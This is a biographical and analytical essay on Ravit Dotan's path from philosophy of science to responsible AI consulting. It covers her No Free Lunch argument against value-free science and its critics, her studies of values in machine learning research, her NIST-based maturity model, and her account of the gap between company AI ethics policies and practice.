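# Ravit Dotan: from the philosophy of science to responsible AI and TechBetter

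## Career from physics student to founder of TechBetter

Ravit Dotan is an Israeli philosopher of science who advises organisations on artificial intelligence and studies how they manage it. She is the founder and chief executive of TechBetter, an AI ethics consulting firm. According to Audible's *Ravit Dotan*, she has advised tech companies, investors and local governments since 2021.

Dotan works in responsible AI, also called AI ethics in practice, which means building, buying and using AI with attention to its effects on people, society and the environment. For example, a company might check whether its hiring software rates men and women differently before selling it, and a city considering buying the software might ask to see the results.

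### From physics to philosophy

Dotan wanted to be a scientist, but she took her first job in tech because it paid better than waiting tables, she told the podcast Humans of AI in November 2023. One of her early employers was an AI company, though she gave that little thought at the time. According to The Org's *Ravit Dotan*, her early work was in quality assurance, which means testing software for faults.

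Dotan earned a bachelor's degree in physics and chemistry and then a master's in philosophy, both at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. She says she switched when she noticed that her questions were not physics questions. People hold up science as the best kind of reasoning, and she wanted to know what made it so good and how it differed from other kinds, which no experiment could tell her.

She went on to a doctorate in philosophy at the University of California, Berkeley, under Shamik Dasgupta and Lara Buchak. In her dissertation, *The Social View of Evidence*, she argued that groups create the links between evidence and what it supports by deliberating, whether in journals, at conferences or in casual talk. Most people assume that these links already exist in the world and only need to be found. Norms govern the deliberation, including norms about which objections matter. In her account,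 red spots became evidence of measles for everyone who accepts the scientific community's norms once that community had reached its conclusion about them and had followed those norms well enough in doing so.

One objection is that this leaves no grounds for criticizing people who deny climate change or refuse vaccines. Dotan replies that a person can deliberate alone, raising objections and answering them, and end up disagreeing with the group. The disagreement is respectable if the person has kept closely to the norms. Feminist scientists who challenged long-standing views in medicine and anthropology had the training to do that. Many opponents of vaccination lack that training, and if they accept other scientific evidence, they are breaking norms they hold themselves. The reply is weaker against someone who rejects scientific norms altogether.

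Dotan also concluded that evidence is political, because a group's values and power structures affect which objections it takes seriously. Her example is from when scientists tested medication only on men. They gave low priority to objections about women's health, which she links to women's political status.

Part of the dissertation rests on the No Free Lunch theorem, a result about the limits of learning algorithms. She had been working with the theorem for some years. In *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, a conference paper from her time as a doctoral student, Dotan (2018) used it to argue that values are essential to choosing between theories. Her interest in machine learning therefore began in her work on the philosophy of science, well before she had clients.

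In 2021 Routledge published *Current Controversies in Philosophy of Science*, a collection Dotan edited with Dasgupta and Brad Weslake. She and Dasgupta also wrote its short introduction, according to Philosophie.ch's *Ravit Dotan*.

### Two posts in Pittsburgh

In May 2021 the Center for Philosophy of Science (2021) at the University of Pittsburgh announced Dotan and Aydin Mohseni as its postdoctoral fellows for 2021–22, which places the end of her doctorate at about that time. For the next year's fellowships, the centre asked for one focused project in the philosophy of science and full-time research in Pittsburgh (PhilJobs, *Postdoctoral Fellow*), and the terms in Dotan's year were presumably similar. The senior visiting fellow in Dotan's year was Heather Douglas, who is known for arguing against the ideal of value-free science, a topic close to Dotan's own.

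Dotan also co-directed the Collaborative AI Responsibility (CAIR) Lab at the University of Pittsburgh's Center for Governance and Markets. Her co-directors were Ilia Murtazashvili, a political economist who studies the governance of new technologies, and Michael Madison, a law professor who writes about how communities govern shared knowledge. *Ravit Dotan, PhD*, a biography from the Boston public broadcaster GBH, also lists her as a co-founder of the lab.

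The lab set out to study everyone with a hand in AI, and not only the engineers. In CAIR Lab's *The Collaborative AI Responsibility (CAIR) Lab* the directors divided the research into three lines:

- **Developing AI.** The lab would build a scale for how far an organisation has come in responsible AI, run experiments to see which interventions raise its score, and chart the current state of whole ecosystems to create benchmarks.
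- **Investing in AI.** It would map what asset managers and asset owners already do about responsible AI, then write frameworks for different kinds of investor.
- **Buying AI.** It would map how public and private bodies choose the AI they buy, and draw up a procurement framework for both.

CAIR Lab's *Private sector group* lists fourteen members of the group, including Gil Luria, who studies organisational climate, and Irit Hadar, who studies how privacy and security get designed into software. The group recruited people from tech companies for interviews about how their employers govern AI. Engineers and anyone else who helped to build AI or set company priorities could take part.

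It is hard to tell whether the lab is still active. Audible's listing for *Ravit Dotan*, a 6 November 2025 episode of the podcast The Road to Accountable AI, names Dotan as the lab's director, as does the lab's own page. But that page is undated and consists almost entirely of plans (the lab "will map", "will develop", "will experiment"). The two sources are decent evidence that she kept the title, but they provide very little evidence of current work.

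### Leaving the academic path

Dotan knew by the end of her doctorate that she did not want to stay in academia, but it took her longer to believe it. She told Ryan Collins in the interview *Dr. Ravit Dotan* that part of her had accepted the idea that only academic research could make her happy.

Small experiences gradually weakened the idea. She and some others put together a syllabus for exploring the world outside the university. It was nothing like an academic syllabus, and she found that she enjoyed the work. Her first informational interview was with a man who came to her yard sale. He cut down trees for a living, had started at the bottom of the company and ended up buying it, and was delighted with his job. Talking to former academics also helped. Collins runs a site for academics who are thinking of leaving, so a positive story suits it, but Dotan was emphatic that she had "zero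 regrets".

Dotan was giving up only a particular kind of research, so she still took a research fellowship and then directed a university lab. She told Collins that a tenure-track job in philosophy would have required work she did not want to do, while other research still interested her. Her goal was "to make all AI responsible", and she thought the best way to pursue it was to work in companies, universities and nonprofits at once. She would learn from companies what works in practice, and academic research would keep her answers rigorous and tied to existing theory.

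She gave Humans of AI a more practical reason. Companies that want to behave well often don't know what to do, and much of the available guidance comes from firms looking for clients, so some of it amounts to marketing. Universities produce too little guidance to make up for this. She had also lost patience with papers about what people could do in theory.

The move also had an intellectual side. In Pondering AI's *Reframing Responsible AI with Ravit Dotan*, a 2025 interview, Dotan said she had first wanted to show engineers that social and political values enter their daily work. Once she was sure of that, her question became how to manage those values well. The people who manage them are mostly in industry, and she wanted to influence what they do.

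### Mission Control, Bria and TechBetter

When Collins interviewed her, Dotan held permanent roles at two startups and did some consulting. She was vice president of responsible AI at Mission Control and responsible AI advocate at Bria. Bria develops generative AI, software that produces new content such as images. Analytics Vidhya's *In Conversation with Ravit Dotan* credits her with leading Bria's AI ethics efforts.

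It is less clear what she changed at either company. When the host of Humans of AI asked which processes or ideas she had brought to product development at Bria, she gave general advice instead of describing Bria's practice. She said companies should start with a single team or product rather than a statement of principles, and should make AI ethics part of the business plan.

Accounts of TechBetter's founding give dates ranging from January 2022 to 2024. The 2024 date cannot be right, because Dotan was already founder and chief executive when she recorded her Humans of AI interview in early November 2023. The episode's page, *On the Intersection of AI, Ethics, and Philosophy with Ravit Dotan*, gives her title, and the host's question about "last week" and the US executive order on AI dates the recording. The European Commission's *Ravit Dotan*, a speaker page for its 2023 social forum, gives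 her the same title, although the Commission may have edited the page later.

TechBetter may have been founded in January 2022, but that date is unconfirmed. Dotan's consulting goes back to 2021, and according to *Ravit Dotan*, a biography from the speakers' agency Champions Speakers, she started out after her doctorate as a "solopreneur", a business of one. She told Collins that she consulted "from time to time" and did not mention a firm. Perhaps she first consulted under her own name and founded the company later, so both the early date and the later ones could have some basis. It is safe to say only that TechBetter existed by November 2023.

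By late 2025, the firm's work had expanded beyond advice on governance, and Dotan was also teaching people to use AI thoughtfully in their jobs.

### Honours and public service

In 2022, a study Dotan co-wrote on the values in machine learning research won a Distinguished Paper award at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), a leading venue for research on AI ethics.

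Dotan's best-known honour is a place on the 2023 list of 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics, which the organisation Women in AI Ethics announced in December 2022. The organisation began in 2018, when Mia Shah-Dand, founder of the firm Lighthouse3, published the first such list to recognise talented women in the field, especially overlooked ones. It now publishes a list every year that includes both newcomers and established figures. Dotan was also among the 40 people interviewed about their careers in the organisation's *AI Ethics Profiles & Career Journeys* (2024).

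Women in AI, a separate organisation with a similar name, made her a finalist for Responsible AI Leader of the Year in its 2025 North American awards. It is a global network of female experts and professionals in the field. *Finalists Announced for Women in AI Awards North America 2025* (Clement, Raj and Sala, 2025) lists 26 finalists in her category and gives her affiliation as TechBetter and SAS, the analytics software company. She was not among the nine winners listed in *Women Leading AI* (Clement, Raj and Sala, 2025), a report on the ceremony in Toronto on 6 June. The European Commission's page for the 2023 forum already lists her as a finalist for a Responsible AI Leader of the Year award, so either she had been a finalist before or someone updated the page later.

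Dotan also holds the AI Governance Professional (AIGP) certificate, which the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) awards to people who pass its exam on overseeing the safe development and use of AI. IAPP's *Ravit Dotan, AIGP* lists her as a 2024–2025 member of the board that develops the exam.

From December 2024 to April 2025, by her own account, she also served on the Acquisition Policy Federal Advisory Committee of the General Services Administration, the agency that handles much of the US government's purchasing. The committee advised the agency on buying AI, including contract terms, staff training and whether government data was ready for use.

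## Why she holds that science and machine learning are not value-free

Philosophers of science distinguish two kinds of value that might guide a scientist. An epistemic value, such as predictive accuracy, is a quality people prize because it helps them reach true beliefs. Thomas Kuhn's list also includes consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. A non-epistemic value is a social, political, moral or practical aim, such as privacy or a wider spread of power.

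According to the ideal of value-free science, only epistemic values should count when scientists decide whether the evidence supports a theory. Other values may still influence what they study. For example, a government can fund cancer research because it wants fewer deaths, but a researcher who accepts a theory about tumours because it would help the hospital's budget violates the ideal. In *For Values in Science*, Brown reports a near consensus among specialists that the ideal is untenable, although new defences of it keep appearing.

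Dotan agrees with the majority, but she thought defenders of the value-free ideal could answer the majority's usual arguments. Some of these arguments concern the consequences of mistakes. For example, a weather service might warn of a flood on thin evidence because a missed flood does more damage than a false alarm. Others draw on episodes from biology or social science. Defenders can reply that these cases show only that scientists are imperfect, or that values matter only in fields with obvious practical stakes. In her 2018 conference paper, Dotan looked to mathematics for an argument that would cover every empirical field and would not depend on human psychology.

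### The argument from the No Free Lunch theorem

Dotan set out the full argument in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning* (2020), published in the philosophy journal *Synthese*. The argument starts from the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. A learning algorithm uses examples with known answers to predict the answers for new cases. According to the theorem, if we average over all possible problems with equal weight, no learning algorithm predicts unseen cases better than any other.

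For example, suppose a hospital has records of past patients and wants to predict whether two new patients, Ann and Ben, will recover. There are four possible outcomes and four possible predictions. The table shows what share of each prediction would be wrong under each outcome.

| Prediction | Both recover | Only Ann recovers | Only Ben recovers | Neither recovers | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
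| Both recover | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Only Ann recovers | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Only Ben recovers | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Neither recovers | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Every prediction has an average error of 50%, no matter how the hospital made it, so an algorithm trained on a million records does no better than a coin toss.

The result depends on giving the four outcomes equal weight. If the hospital thought there was a 70% chance that both patients would recover and a 10% chance of each of the other three outcomes, predicting two recoveries would have an expected error of 20%, and predicting none would have an expected error of 80%. Dotan uses equal weights because she wants to assume nothing about the problem except that the answer fits the data already seen.

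She then moves from algorithms to theories. The theorem compares algorithms only by the predictions or hypotheses they produce, so she takes it to apply to those hypotheses too. If we make no assumptions about the problem, all the hypotheses that fit past data have the same expected error, so a scientist can't choose between two of them on accuracy alone.

The scientist might turn to another epistemic value, such as simplicity, which counts as epistemic only if simpler theories are more likely to be true. But the theorem also applies to an algorithm that always picks the simplest hypothesis. In the hospital example, "both recover" may be the simplest prediction, and its average error is still 50%. So Dotan argues that anyone who relies on simplicity, or on any other epistemic value, has to justify it without appealing to accuracy. She doubts that a purely epistemic justification is available.

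She concludes that scientists need non-epistemic values to choose between theories, since these are the "natural candidates" for filling the gap. If she is right, this holds even in the most abstract fields and even for a reasoner with no human limitations. She also argues that the problem is separate from David Hume's problem of induction, the question of what justifies reasoning from past cases to new ones.

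### Objections to the argument

Much of the criticism concerns the equal weights. One published objection is that they are just the Principle of Indifference, an old rule of treating all possibilities as equally likely when nothing is known about them. This rule gives contradictory answers when someone redescribes the problem.

Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and we want to know the chance that a cube's side is at most 1 cm. We know nothing else about the cubes. If we count two possibilities, that the side is at most 1 cm or that it is longer, the rule gives one half. Cubes with sides of at most 1 cm also have faces of at most 1 square centimetre, so if we sort the cubes by face area into four bands, each 1 square centimetre wide, the rule gives one quarter. If we sort them by volume into eight equal bands, it gives one eighth.

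If Dotan insisted that one of these descriptions is right, she would be making an assumption about the problem, and she chose equal weights to avoid assumptions. She could also say that people need non-epistemic values to pick a description, but that is close to what she set out to prove.

Wolpert, the theorem's author, does not think everything depends on equal weights. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), he considers different priors, which are ways of weighting the possibilities in advance. Loosely speaking, he says, there are "as many priors" on which one algorithm beats another as there are priors on which it loses. This helps Dotan less than it might seem to, because counting priors this way treats them all as equally important, so the problem of equal weights arises again for the priors themselves.

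In *Non-epistemic Values and the Automation of Science*, Sikorski and Liu (2025) deny her claim that the theorem gives all hypotheses the same average expected error.

Sterkenburg takes a slightly different view in *Values in Machine Learning*, a draft from December 2025. He thinks the claim does follow from the version of the theorem that Dotan uses, but only because equal weights describe a world in which nobody can learn anything. In the hospital example, Ben's chances would stay at exactly 50% after Ann recovered, and even after a million recoveries.

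But Sterkenburg also points out that Dotan only needs a weaker claim, that data can't settle the choice of theory without some further assumption. Other versions of the theorem establish this without equal weights, because they show that every learning algorithm is likely to do badly in some possible situation. The objections to equal weights therefore defeat her claim that all hypotheses are equally accurate, but not the weaker one.

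She still has to show that the further assumption involves non-epistemic values, and Sterkenburg thinks she draws this conclusion too quickly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, had already argued that many standard algorithms use both data and a model supplied by the user, which contains assumptions about the subject. These assumptions can be ordinary factual beliefs. For example, a chemist who believes that every crystalline substance has one characteristic form can predict the form of a salt from a single sample. The chemist makes this assumption to predict accurately, not to serve a social aim.

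Dotan could ask what justifies the chemist's belief. If the answer is more data, interpreting that data takes further assumptions, and so on without end. But if this regress means that nothing ultimately justifies our assumptions, moral and political values don't justify them either, as Sterkenburg says about arguments of this type. Wanting a fairer world gives the chemist no reason to expect salt crystals to match. The step from a gap in the evidence to non-epistemic values is the weakest part of Dotan's argument.

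Sikorski and Liu also offer an example of value-free justification. Robot Scientist, an automated laboratory system from 2004, can propose hypotheses, design and run experiments, and interpret the results. They argue that only epistemic values affect how it builds and tests hypotheses.

Whether a machine learning method is value-free depends partly on how its designers made their choices, and Sterkenburg's work gives some reason to doubt that they choose on epistemic grounds alone. He looks at a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in the 1980s to read handwritten digits. Their training method needed a measure of error that changes smoothly, so they could not use a simple count of mistakes. Theorists also tend to assume that examples come independently from one unchanging source, partly because this makes the mathematics easier. Because these reasons are practical rather than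 epistemic, Sterkenburg ends up agreeing with Dotan that machine learning is not value-free.

He supports a weaker claim than the one Dotan originally made, though. Many of the values he identifies are matters of convenience, and they play a role because people have limited data and computing power. Dotan wanted to show that science would need non-epistemic values "regardless of human limitations".

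She does not seem to have replied to any of these critics in print. Other philosophers have reached similar conclusions through different arguments. For instance, Johnson uses arguments from feminist philosophy of science in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*.

### How deep learning changed the tests

Even if the theorem did show that non-epistemic values are unavoidable, it would not identify which ones are involved. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Dotan took up that question with Smitha Milli, a computer scientist there.

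In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2020) examine how machine learning comes to favour one kind of model over another. They use the term model-type for a family of models that guides what its followers research. Decision trees are one model-type, and deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, is another. Researchers who commit to a model-type look within it for solutions to the problems it handles badly, and they build the tools it needs. For example, Google and Facebook developed software that made deep learning models much easier to create, which strengthened deep learning's position.

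Dotan and Milli argue that the rise of a model-type also changes how researchers judge models. Their main example is ImageNet, a database of more than 14 million images used for an annual competition from 2010 to 2017. Entrants sorted images into 1,000 classes. Nobody entered a deep learning model in the first two years, when the best error rate was 25.8%. In 2012 the only deep learning entry, AlexNet, won with an error rate of 16.4%, about ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. By 2014 nearly all the entries used deep learning.

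Dotan and Milli question the usual explanation that deep learning won because it was better. They ask why this win mattered so much when Jürgen Schmidhuber's team had already won four computer vision competitions with deep learning between May 2011 and September 2012, with far less effect on the field. Deep learning was also weaker than some rivals at causal and logical reasoning at the time, and researchers could have treated those problems as the important ones.

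Size was one thing that set ImageNet apart. The 2010 competition had 1,461,406 images, about 74 times as many as its established rival, PASCAL VOC. Some researchers had doubted that such a large database would be useful, but after 2012 many came to see more data as the way to make progress. Researchers at OpenAI found that the computing power used for leading results also grew faster, doubling about every two years before 2012 and about every three and a half months afterwards.

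With little data, other types of model often do better than deep learning, but deep learning pulls ahead as the amount of data grows. So in Dotan and Milli's view, a field that tests its models with huge datasets and powerful computers biases the comparison toward deep learning.

Dotan and Milli argue that such tests also favour large organisations, because few others can afford the specialised chips or collect enough data. Small groups then have to rent computing power from the big companies or work on something else. Dotan and Milli think cheaper chips would not fully solve this, and they borrow a comparison from the philosopher Kevin Elliott. Golden rice is engineered to contain vitamin A. Even if the seed is cheap, farmers who plant it may come to depend on the companies that sell the pesticides and fertilisers used with it. They could avoid this by growing local crops that are naturally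 rich in the vitamin.

Machine learning also affects privacy and the environment, because large datasets often contain information about people and training large models uses a lot of energy. Accuracy isn't a neutral measure either. A US lender can't legally refuse loans to single people, even if the data show that they repay less often, because the law puts fair treatment ahead of more accurate prediction.

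Dotan and Milli argue that even if researchers simply took advantage of better chips and bigger datasets as these became available, having the tools doesn't settle whether we ought to measure progress with them. That seems right, but deep learning may still have earned its success on the measure most people cared about. Dotan and Milli also rely on one case, which can't show that every model-type changes the tests in its own favour. The narrower point is more convincing: if the field had ranked models by accuracy for a given amount of data or computing power, it might have ranked them differently.

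### The values in 100 influential papers

Dotan's next study of the field, *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, had a broader base. It examined 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the most prestigious machine learning conferences. To compare eras, it included papers from 2008 and 2009 and from 2018 and 2019. Abeba Birhane, Pratyusha Kalluri, Dallas Card, William Agnew, Dotan and Michelle Bao contributed equally to the study. It was one of two papers to win FAccT's *Distinguished Paper Award* in 2022.

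The team read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences by hand. They defined a value as any property that people consider desirable in machine learning research. They began with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier work, and added other values as they found them. They also recorded how each paper justified its project, whether it discussed possible harms, and who had employed or funded its authors.

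Performance was the most common value, appearing in 96% of the papers, followed by generalization (89%), building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%). Autonomy, justice and respect for persons did not appear in any of the papers.

Most of the papers (68%) did not mention any need in society that the work might meet, and only 4% made a rigorous case for such a link. One paper discussed possible harms and another mentioned them briefly. The other 98, which included work on face-swapping and on identifying people in images, did not mention them.

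Between the two periods, the share of papers with corporate authors or funding rose from 45% to 79%, and the share with ties to the biggest tech companies rose from 21% to 66%.

Two people independently labelled 40% of the papers and agreed 87% of the time on the values in individual sentences. They agreed only moderately on which values a whole paper contained (0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed more closely about harms (0.79), which makes the most striking result one of the more reliable ones.

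The silence about harms is harder to interpret. Researchers write conference papers to please reviewers and have little space, so the figures are better evidence of what the conferences rewarded than of what the researchers cared about. The papers also date from before NeurIPS introduced broader impact statements in 2020, so the 98% figure may not describe later work.

Birhane and colleagues argue that researchers define performance in ways that have social effects. This answers a defender of value-free science, who could accept all these numbers because performance looks like an epistemic value and the ideal allows social values to influence which projects people choose. Researchers usually average accuracy over all individual cases, for example, so a model can score well while failing a small group of people. Similarly, although 84% of the papers valued efficiency, only 15% of those papers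 valued needing few resources. Researchers mostly wanted efficiency to build bigger models, which helps those who already have the most computing power.

This is evidence that values that seem technical can have political effects. The team says only that the growing corporate presence is consistent with values that centralise power, and the evidence doesn't show that the companies caused the field to adopt those values.

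In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) looked for similar patterns in a much larger sample. They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand, used them to build software that detects ten values from the words in a sentence, and ran it on 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Researchers in computer vision and other AI subfields stressed performance, generalizability and novelty, all among the leading values in the smaller study. But researchers in older fields such as operating systems also emphasised performance, so that priority isn't unique to machine learning.

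Jiang and colleagues examined a larger sample in less depth. Birhane and colleagues had warned that keyword methods catch the most easily spotted values and miss subtler ones. Abstracts also leave little room for discussing harms. Jiang and colleagues support the finding about which values are most prominent in AI research, but they did not test whether those values concentrate power or whether full papers still ignore harms.

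## Why company AI ethics policies fail, and how to measure progress

Many companies have published AI ethics principles, but Dotan argues that few have changed their practices to match. Her main figures come from *Evaluating AI Governance* (2024), a report on companies' public disclosures that she wrote with Gil Rosenthal and four others. In 2022, 76% of large companies reported making AI ethics commitments, employing AI ethics staff or promoting ideas about the subject. Only 9% reported documenting their data and models, and 2% keeping a log of incidents. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) quotes these results without describing the sample or the method, so it is hard to judge how widely they apply.

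The figures also cover only what companies chose to disclose. Companies have much more reason to publicise their principles than their mistakes, so some of the other 98% may keep private incident logs.

Other groups have found a similar gap. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on their social impact, assessed 200 tech companies and found that 77 had public AI principles but only 24 explained how they governed AI internally. Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), produced with UNESCO, covers almost 3,000 companies. Of these, 43.7% publicly communicate an AI strategy, while 2.7% report having a formal registry of their AI models, according to Altiorem's summary of the findings, *Responsible AI in practice*.

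The exact numbers depend heavily on the sample and the definitions. In the same dataset, 40% of companies report that a board or committee oversees AI, but ISS Governance's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) found that only 8% of 3,048 US companies disclosed board oversight. These counts also rely largely on what companies report about themselves. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), which Dotan co-wrote, points out that there is little evidence about how organisations produce and use such documents.

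### A scale for judging AI risk management

To help companies close the gap, Dotan and four co-authors designed a maturity model, a staged scale for judging how well an organisation has developed a capability. They based it on the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Her co-authors were Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, Ravi Madhavan of the University of Pittsburgh, Jeanna Matthews of Clarkson University and Joshua Scarpino of TrustEngine.

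Microsoft and Salesforce already had maturity models for AI ethics, but Dotan and colleagues thought these suited large corporations. Microsoft's model puts support from senior management at the last stage, whereas in a small company the founder often starts the work. Salesforce's model begins with policies, but one startup told the team it worried that its lack of written policies would hide the work it was doing. The team also saw a conflict of interest in letting big tech companies define good governance while they lobby over AI regulation.

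The team considered using the EU AI Act, but many of its requirements apply only to high-risk systems, and the team did not want companies to treat the model as a legal checklist. In *Guardrails*, a section of her newsletter, Dotan (2025) lists later work that combines the two, including a white paper from August 2024 and a set of 12 questions from November 2024.

The questionnaire has about 60 statements, grouped into nine topics. Each statement describes an action that someone can check, such as regularly evaluating the system for bias and documenting the findings. The team left out claims like "Our AI systems are fair". Some topics apply from the planning stage, and others apply only once the company is building or using the system. An assessor with little time can score the nine topics and skip the individual statements.

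The assessor gives each topic or statement a rating of low, medium or high on three measures:

- **Coverage** is how many of the activities that NIST recommends the company carries out.
- **Robustness** is how well it carries them out. Trained people should do the work regularly, with enough time and money, under company-wide policies that adapt to change. Senior managers and the main departments should take part.
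- **Input diversity** is how many kinds of people the company consults, both inside and outside.

A low rating is worth one point, a medium rating two and a high rating three. The total gives a score from 1 to 5.

| Total points | Score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–7 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 |

A company that does everything NIST recommends, and does it well, still can't score above 3 if it consults almost nobody. The scale only partly addresses the startup's complaint, because robustness includes having company-wide policies. A startup without them would probably lose a point for robustness, though it could still score 4.

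Dotan and colleagues tried the model on two companies, scoring each on the topic "Measuring risk" from a single public document. For OpenAI, they used a 1,200-word statement from April 2023 on its approach to safety. For Duolingo, the language-learning company, they used an 18-page set of standards for its English test.

| Company | Coverage | Robustness | Input diversity | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
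| OpenAI | Low | Low | Low | 3 | 1 |
| Duolingo | High | Medium | Low | 6 | 3 |

OpenAI's statement covered only two of the risk areas NIST lists, performance and privacy, although it added child protection. It reported that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content, but did not explain how the company had measured this or how often the model was still wrong. Duolingo's standards covered most of the areas and set out goals and procedures for them. Duolingo lost a point on robustness because the document did not show that staff followed the procedures. It did badly on input diversity because the standards did not require staff to consult test takers or universities.

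The example also shows how much a score depends on the choice of document. In December 2023 OpenAI published a detailed 27-page plan for catastrophic risks. Dotan and colleagues thought it promised much more robust work, but only on that one kind of risk. Scoring public documents can also reward good writing rather than good practice. An assessor with access to staff and internal records could better judge what the company does.

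Assessors can then average the scores within each of the framework's four parts: Map (learning about risks), Measure (assessing them), Manage (acting on them) and Govern (organising the work across the company). Suppose a firm that sells hiring software scores 5 for its ethics policies and 4 for staff training, but 1 for checking bias and 2 for checking privacy. It averages 4.5 on these Govern items and 1.5 on these Measure items, a gap that an overall average of 3 would hide. Dotan and colleagues say that high scores on Govern and low scores elsewhere may be a sign of ethics washing, which means presenting an organisation as ethical without matching conduct.

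An assessor who has scored the individual statements can also average the scores by subject. This can expose a company that boasts about privacy and security but ignores fairness.

### How far the model has been tested

The team tried out the model with startup leaders, investors and AI ethics experts, including NIST staff who had helped develop the framework. They used a convenience sample, meaning people they could easily reach, and revised the model based on the feedback. This was a reasonable way to improve the questions, but it could not show whether two assessors would give the same company similar scores, or whether companies with high scores do less harm.

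Dotan and colleagues expected assessors to differ widely. In 2024 they were running group exercises to see how people used the scale, and they planned to assess a wide range of companies. They call the subjectivity "a feature, not a bug", because assessors must give evidence that others can examine. This approach works for a company trying to improve, but it is less helpful to an investor comparing two companies that different people have scored.

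The model also evaluates processes rather than results. A company could test for bias every month, document everything and still sell a biased product. In a review of research on responsible AI, Horneber calls this means-end decoupling, where an organisation carries out its policy but the policy does not achieve its purpose. Dotan and colleagues focused on processes because the meaning of fairness depends on context and they wanted to let organisations interpret it for themselves. They acknowledge that this leaves room for ethics washing.

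The framework behind the model is also being revised, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The maturity model includes statements about environmental impact and bias, and Dotan and her co-authors chose the framework partly because it gave weight to marginalised people. If NIST drops or weakens that material, they will have to either follow NIST or keep their own standards and lose some of the authority they wanted from it.

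### Four combinations of saying and doing

Dotan then turned from measuring the gap to asking how it arises. For this she borrowed the idea of decoupling from organisational psychology. It means a gap between what an organisation says in its policies and what it does. On Pondering AI she described four combinations:

| | The company does the work | The company does not do the work |
|---|---|---|
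| **It has a policy** | The ideal | Decoupling: the policy has no effect, and this may be ethics washing |
| **It has no policy** | Decoupling: good practice that can easily disappear | Inaction, which Dotan treats as a separate problem |

This makes decoupling broader than ethics washing, since a company with good habits and no policy is decoupled but isn't misleading anyone. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, draws a related distinction. High-level principles lend themselves to ethics washing, but publishing them is ethics washing only if the company fails to turn them into regular practice.

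Dotan and her co-authors examined all four combinations in a qualitative study with 32 participants. She does not seem to have published it yet, and on the podcast she does not say how many companies were involved or how the team chose them.

The most common approach in the large companies was to appoint someone to be in charge, write layers of policy and require approval for new features. To get approval, staff had to fill in a form, go before a committee, or both. Some told the researchers that they avoided the process even when it was mandatory, for example by presenting a new feature as part of an older one. Product teams also came to see the ethics team as an obstacle.

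Other large companies had such elaborate frameworks that they held back from using AI at all, because they knew the rules would be hard to follow. At others, the person responsible for a policy could not say how its implementation was going and sometimes did not know who could.

Small companies tended to avoid policies, especially in their early days, because they wanted to stay free to change course quickly. Some did good work anyway, but Dotan thinks they risk losing it as they grow. Others wrote AI ethics documents for outsiders and ignored them internally. In one extreme case, the company had never intended to follow its document. She saw nothing like this in the large companies, and suggests they may face more scrutiny. Small companies may also have more to gain from such documents, since some compete with bigger rivals by promising to be more responsible.

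Other research supports Dotan's account of large companies. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) draws on 25 interviews with people who work on AI ethics in technology companies, and on observations at industry workshops and training programmes. Colleagues mostly liked the ethics workers' goals, but the workers still ran into many obstacles and had to rely on persuasion and diplomacy. There seems to be less evidence on small companies, so Dotan's account of them depends more on her own 32 participants.

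### Whether responsibility slows innovation

Dotan attributes the common industry complaint that responsibility stifles innovation to the way companies set up their ethics teams. If a team's only job is to approve or block other people's work, it will slow them down. She would rather companies treated the whole task as adopting AI "the right way", with no separate project for responsibility. She also thinks good governance can speed up adoption, because companies hold back when they don't know how to handle the risks.

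Her evidence for the last point is thin. She recalled a US Census survey in which few businesses used AI, and guessed that worry was the reason, but businesses may also hold back because of cost or because they have no use for it. Her reply also addresses only unnecessary delay. In the same interview she said that people should discuss which uses of AI to pursue and which to avoid. A company that takes this seriously will sometimes abandon a product that would have made money, even with a better-organised ethics team.

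### Her remedies

Dotan repeats her advice from Humans of AI to start small. She would begin with the units that care most about the issue or are most affected by it, build processes that help them, and then extend those processes to everyone else. She worries that writing a grand framework makes people feel they have already done their good deed. She compares this to research suggesting that companies with diversity policies can be more biased in hiring, though she was recalling that research from memory.

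She also wants human resources, internal communications and senior leaders to take part, because engineers can fix problems only if the organisation allows it. She suggests that companies measure their own decoupling and try to reduce it. The maturity model could help, since it can show high scores for policy next to low scores for practice.

But a score doesn't show a manager how to get a reluctant product team to cooperate. According to Audible's summary of her November 2025 interview on The Road to Accountable AI, Dotan similarly complained that frameworks prescribe what a company should have but ignore the realities of getting it done. She also said in the interview that ethics teams lack power and that incentives discourage engineers from raising concerns.

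Starting small may not work as well in large companies as she hopes. She bases the idea partly on small companies, where successes were more common in her study. But small companies often behave responsibly because the founder cares, and she accepts that a founder's influence fades as the company grows. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* adds that decoupling can come from below, when individuals face uncertainty, conflicting incentives or badly defined roles, all of which a keen team in a large company would face.

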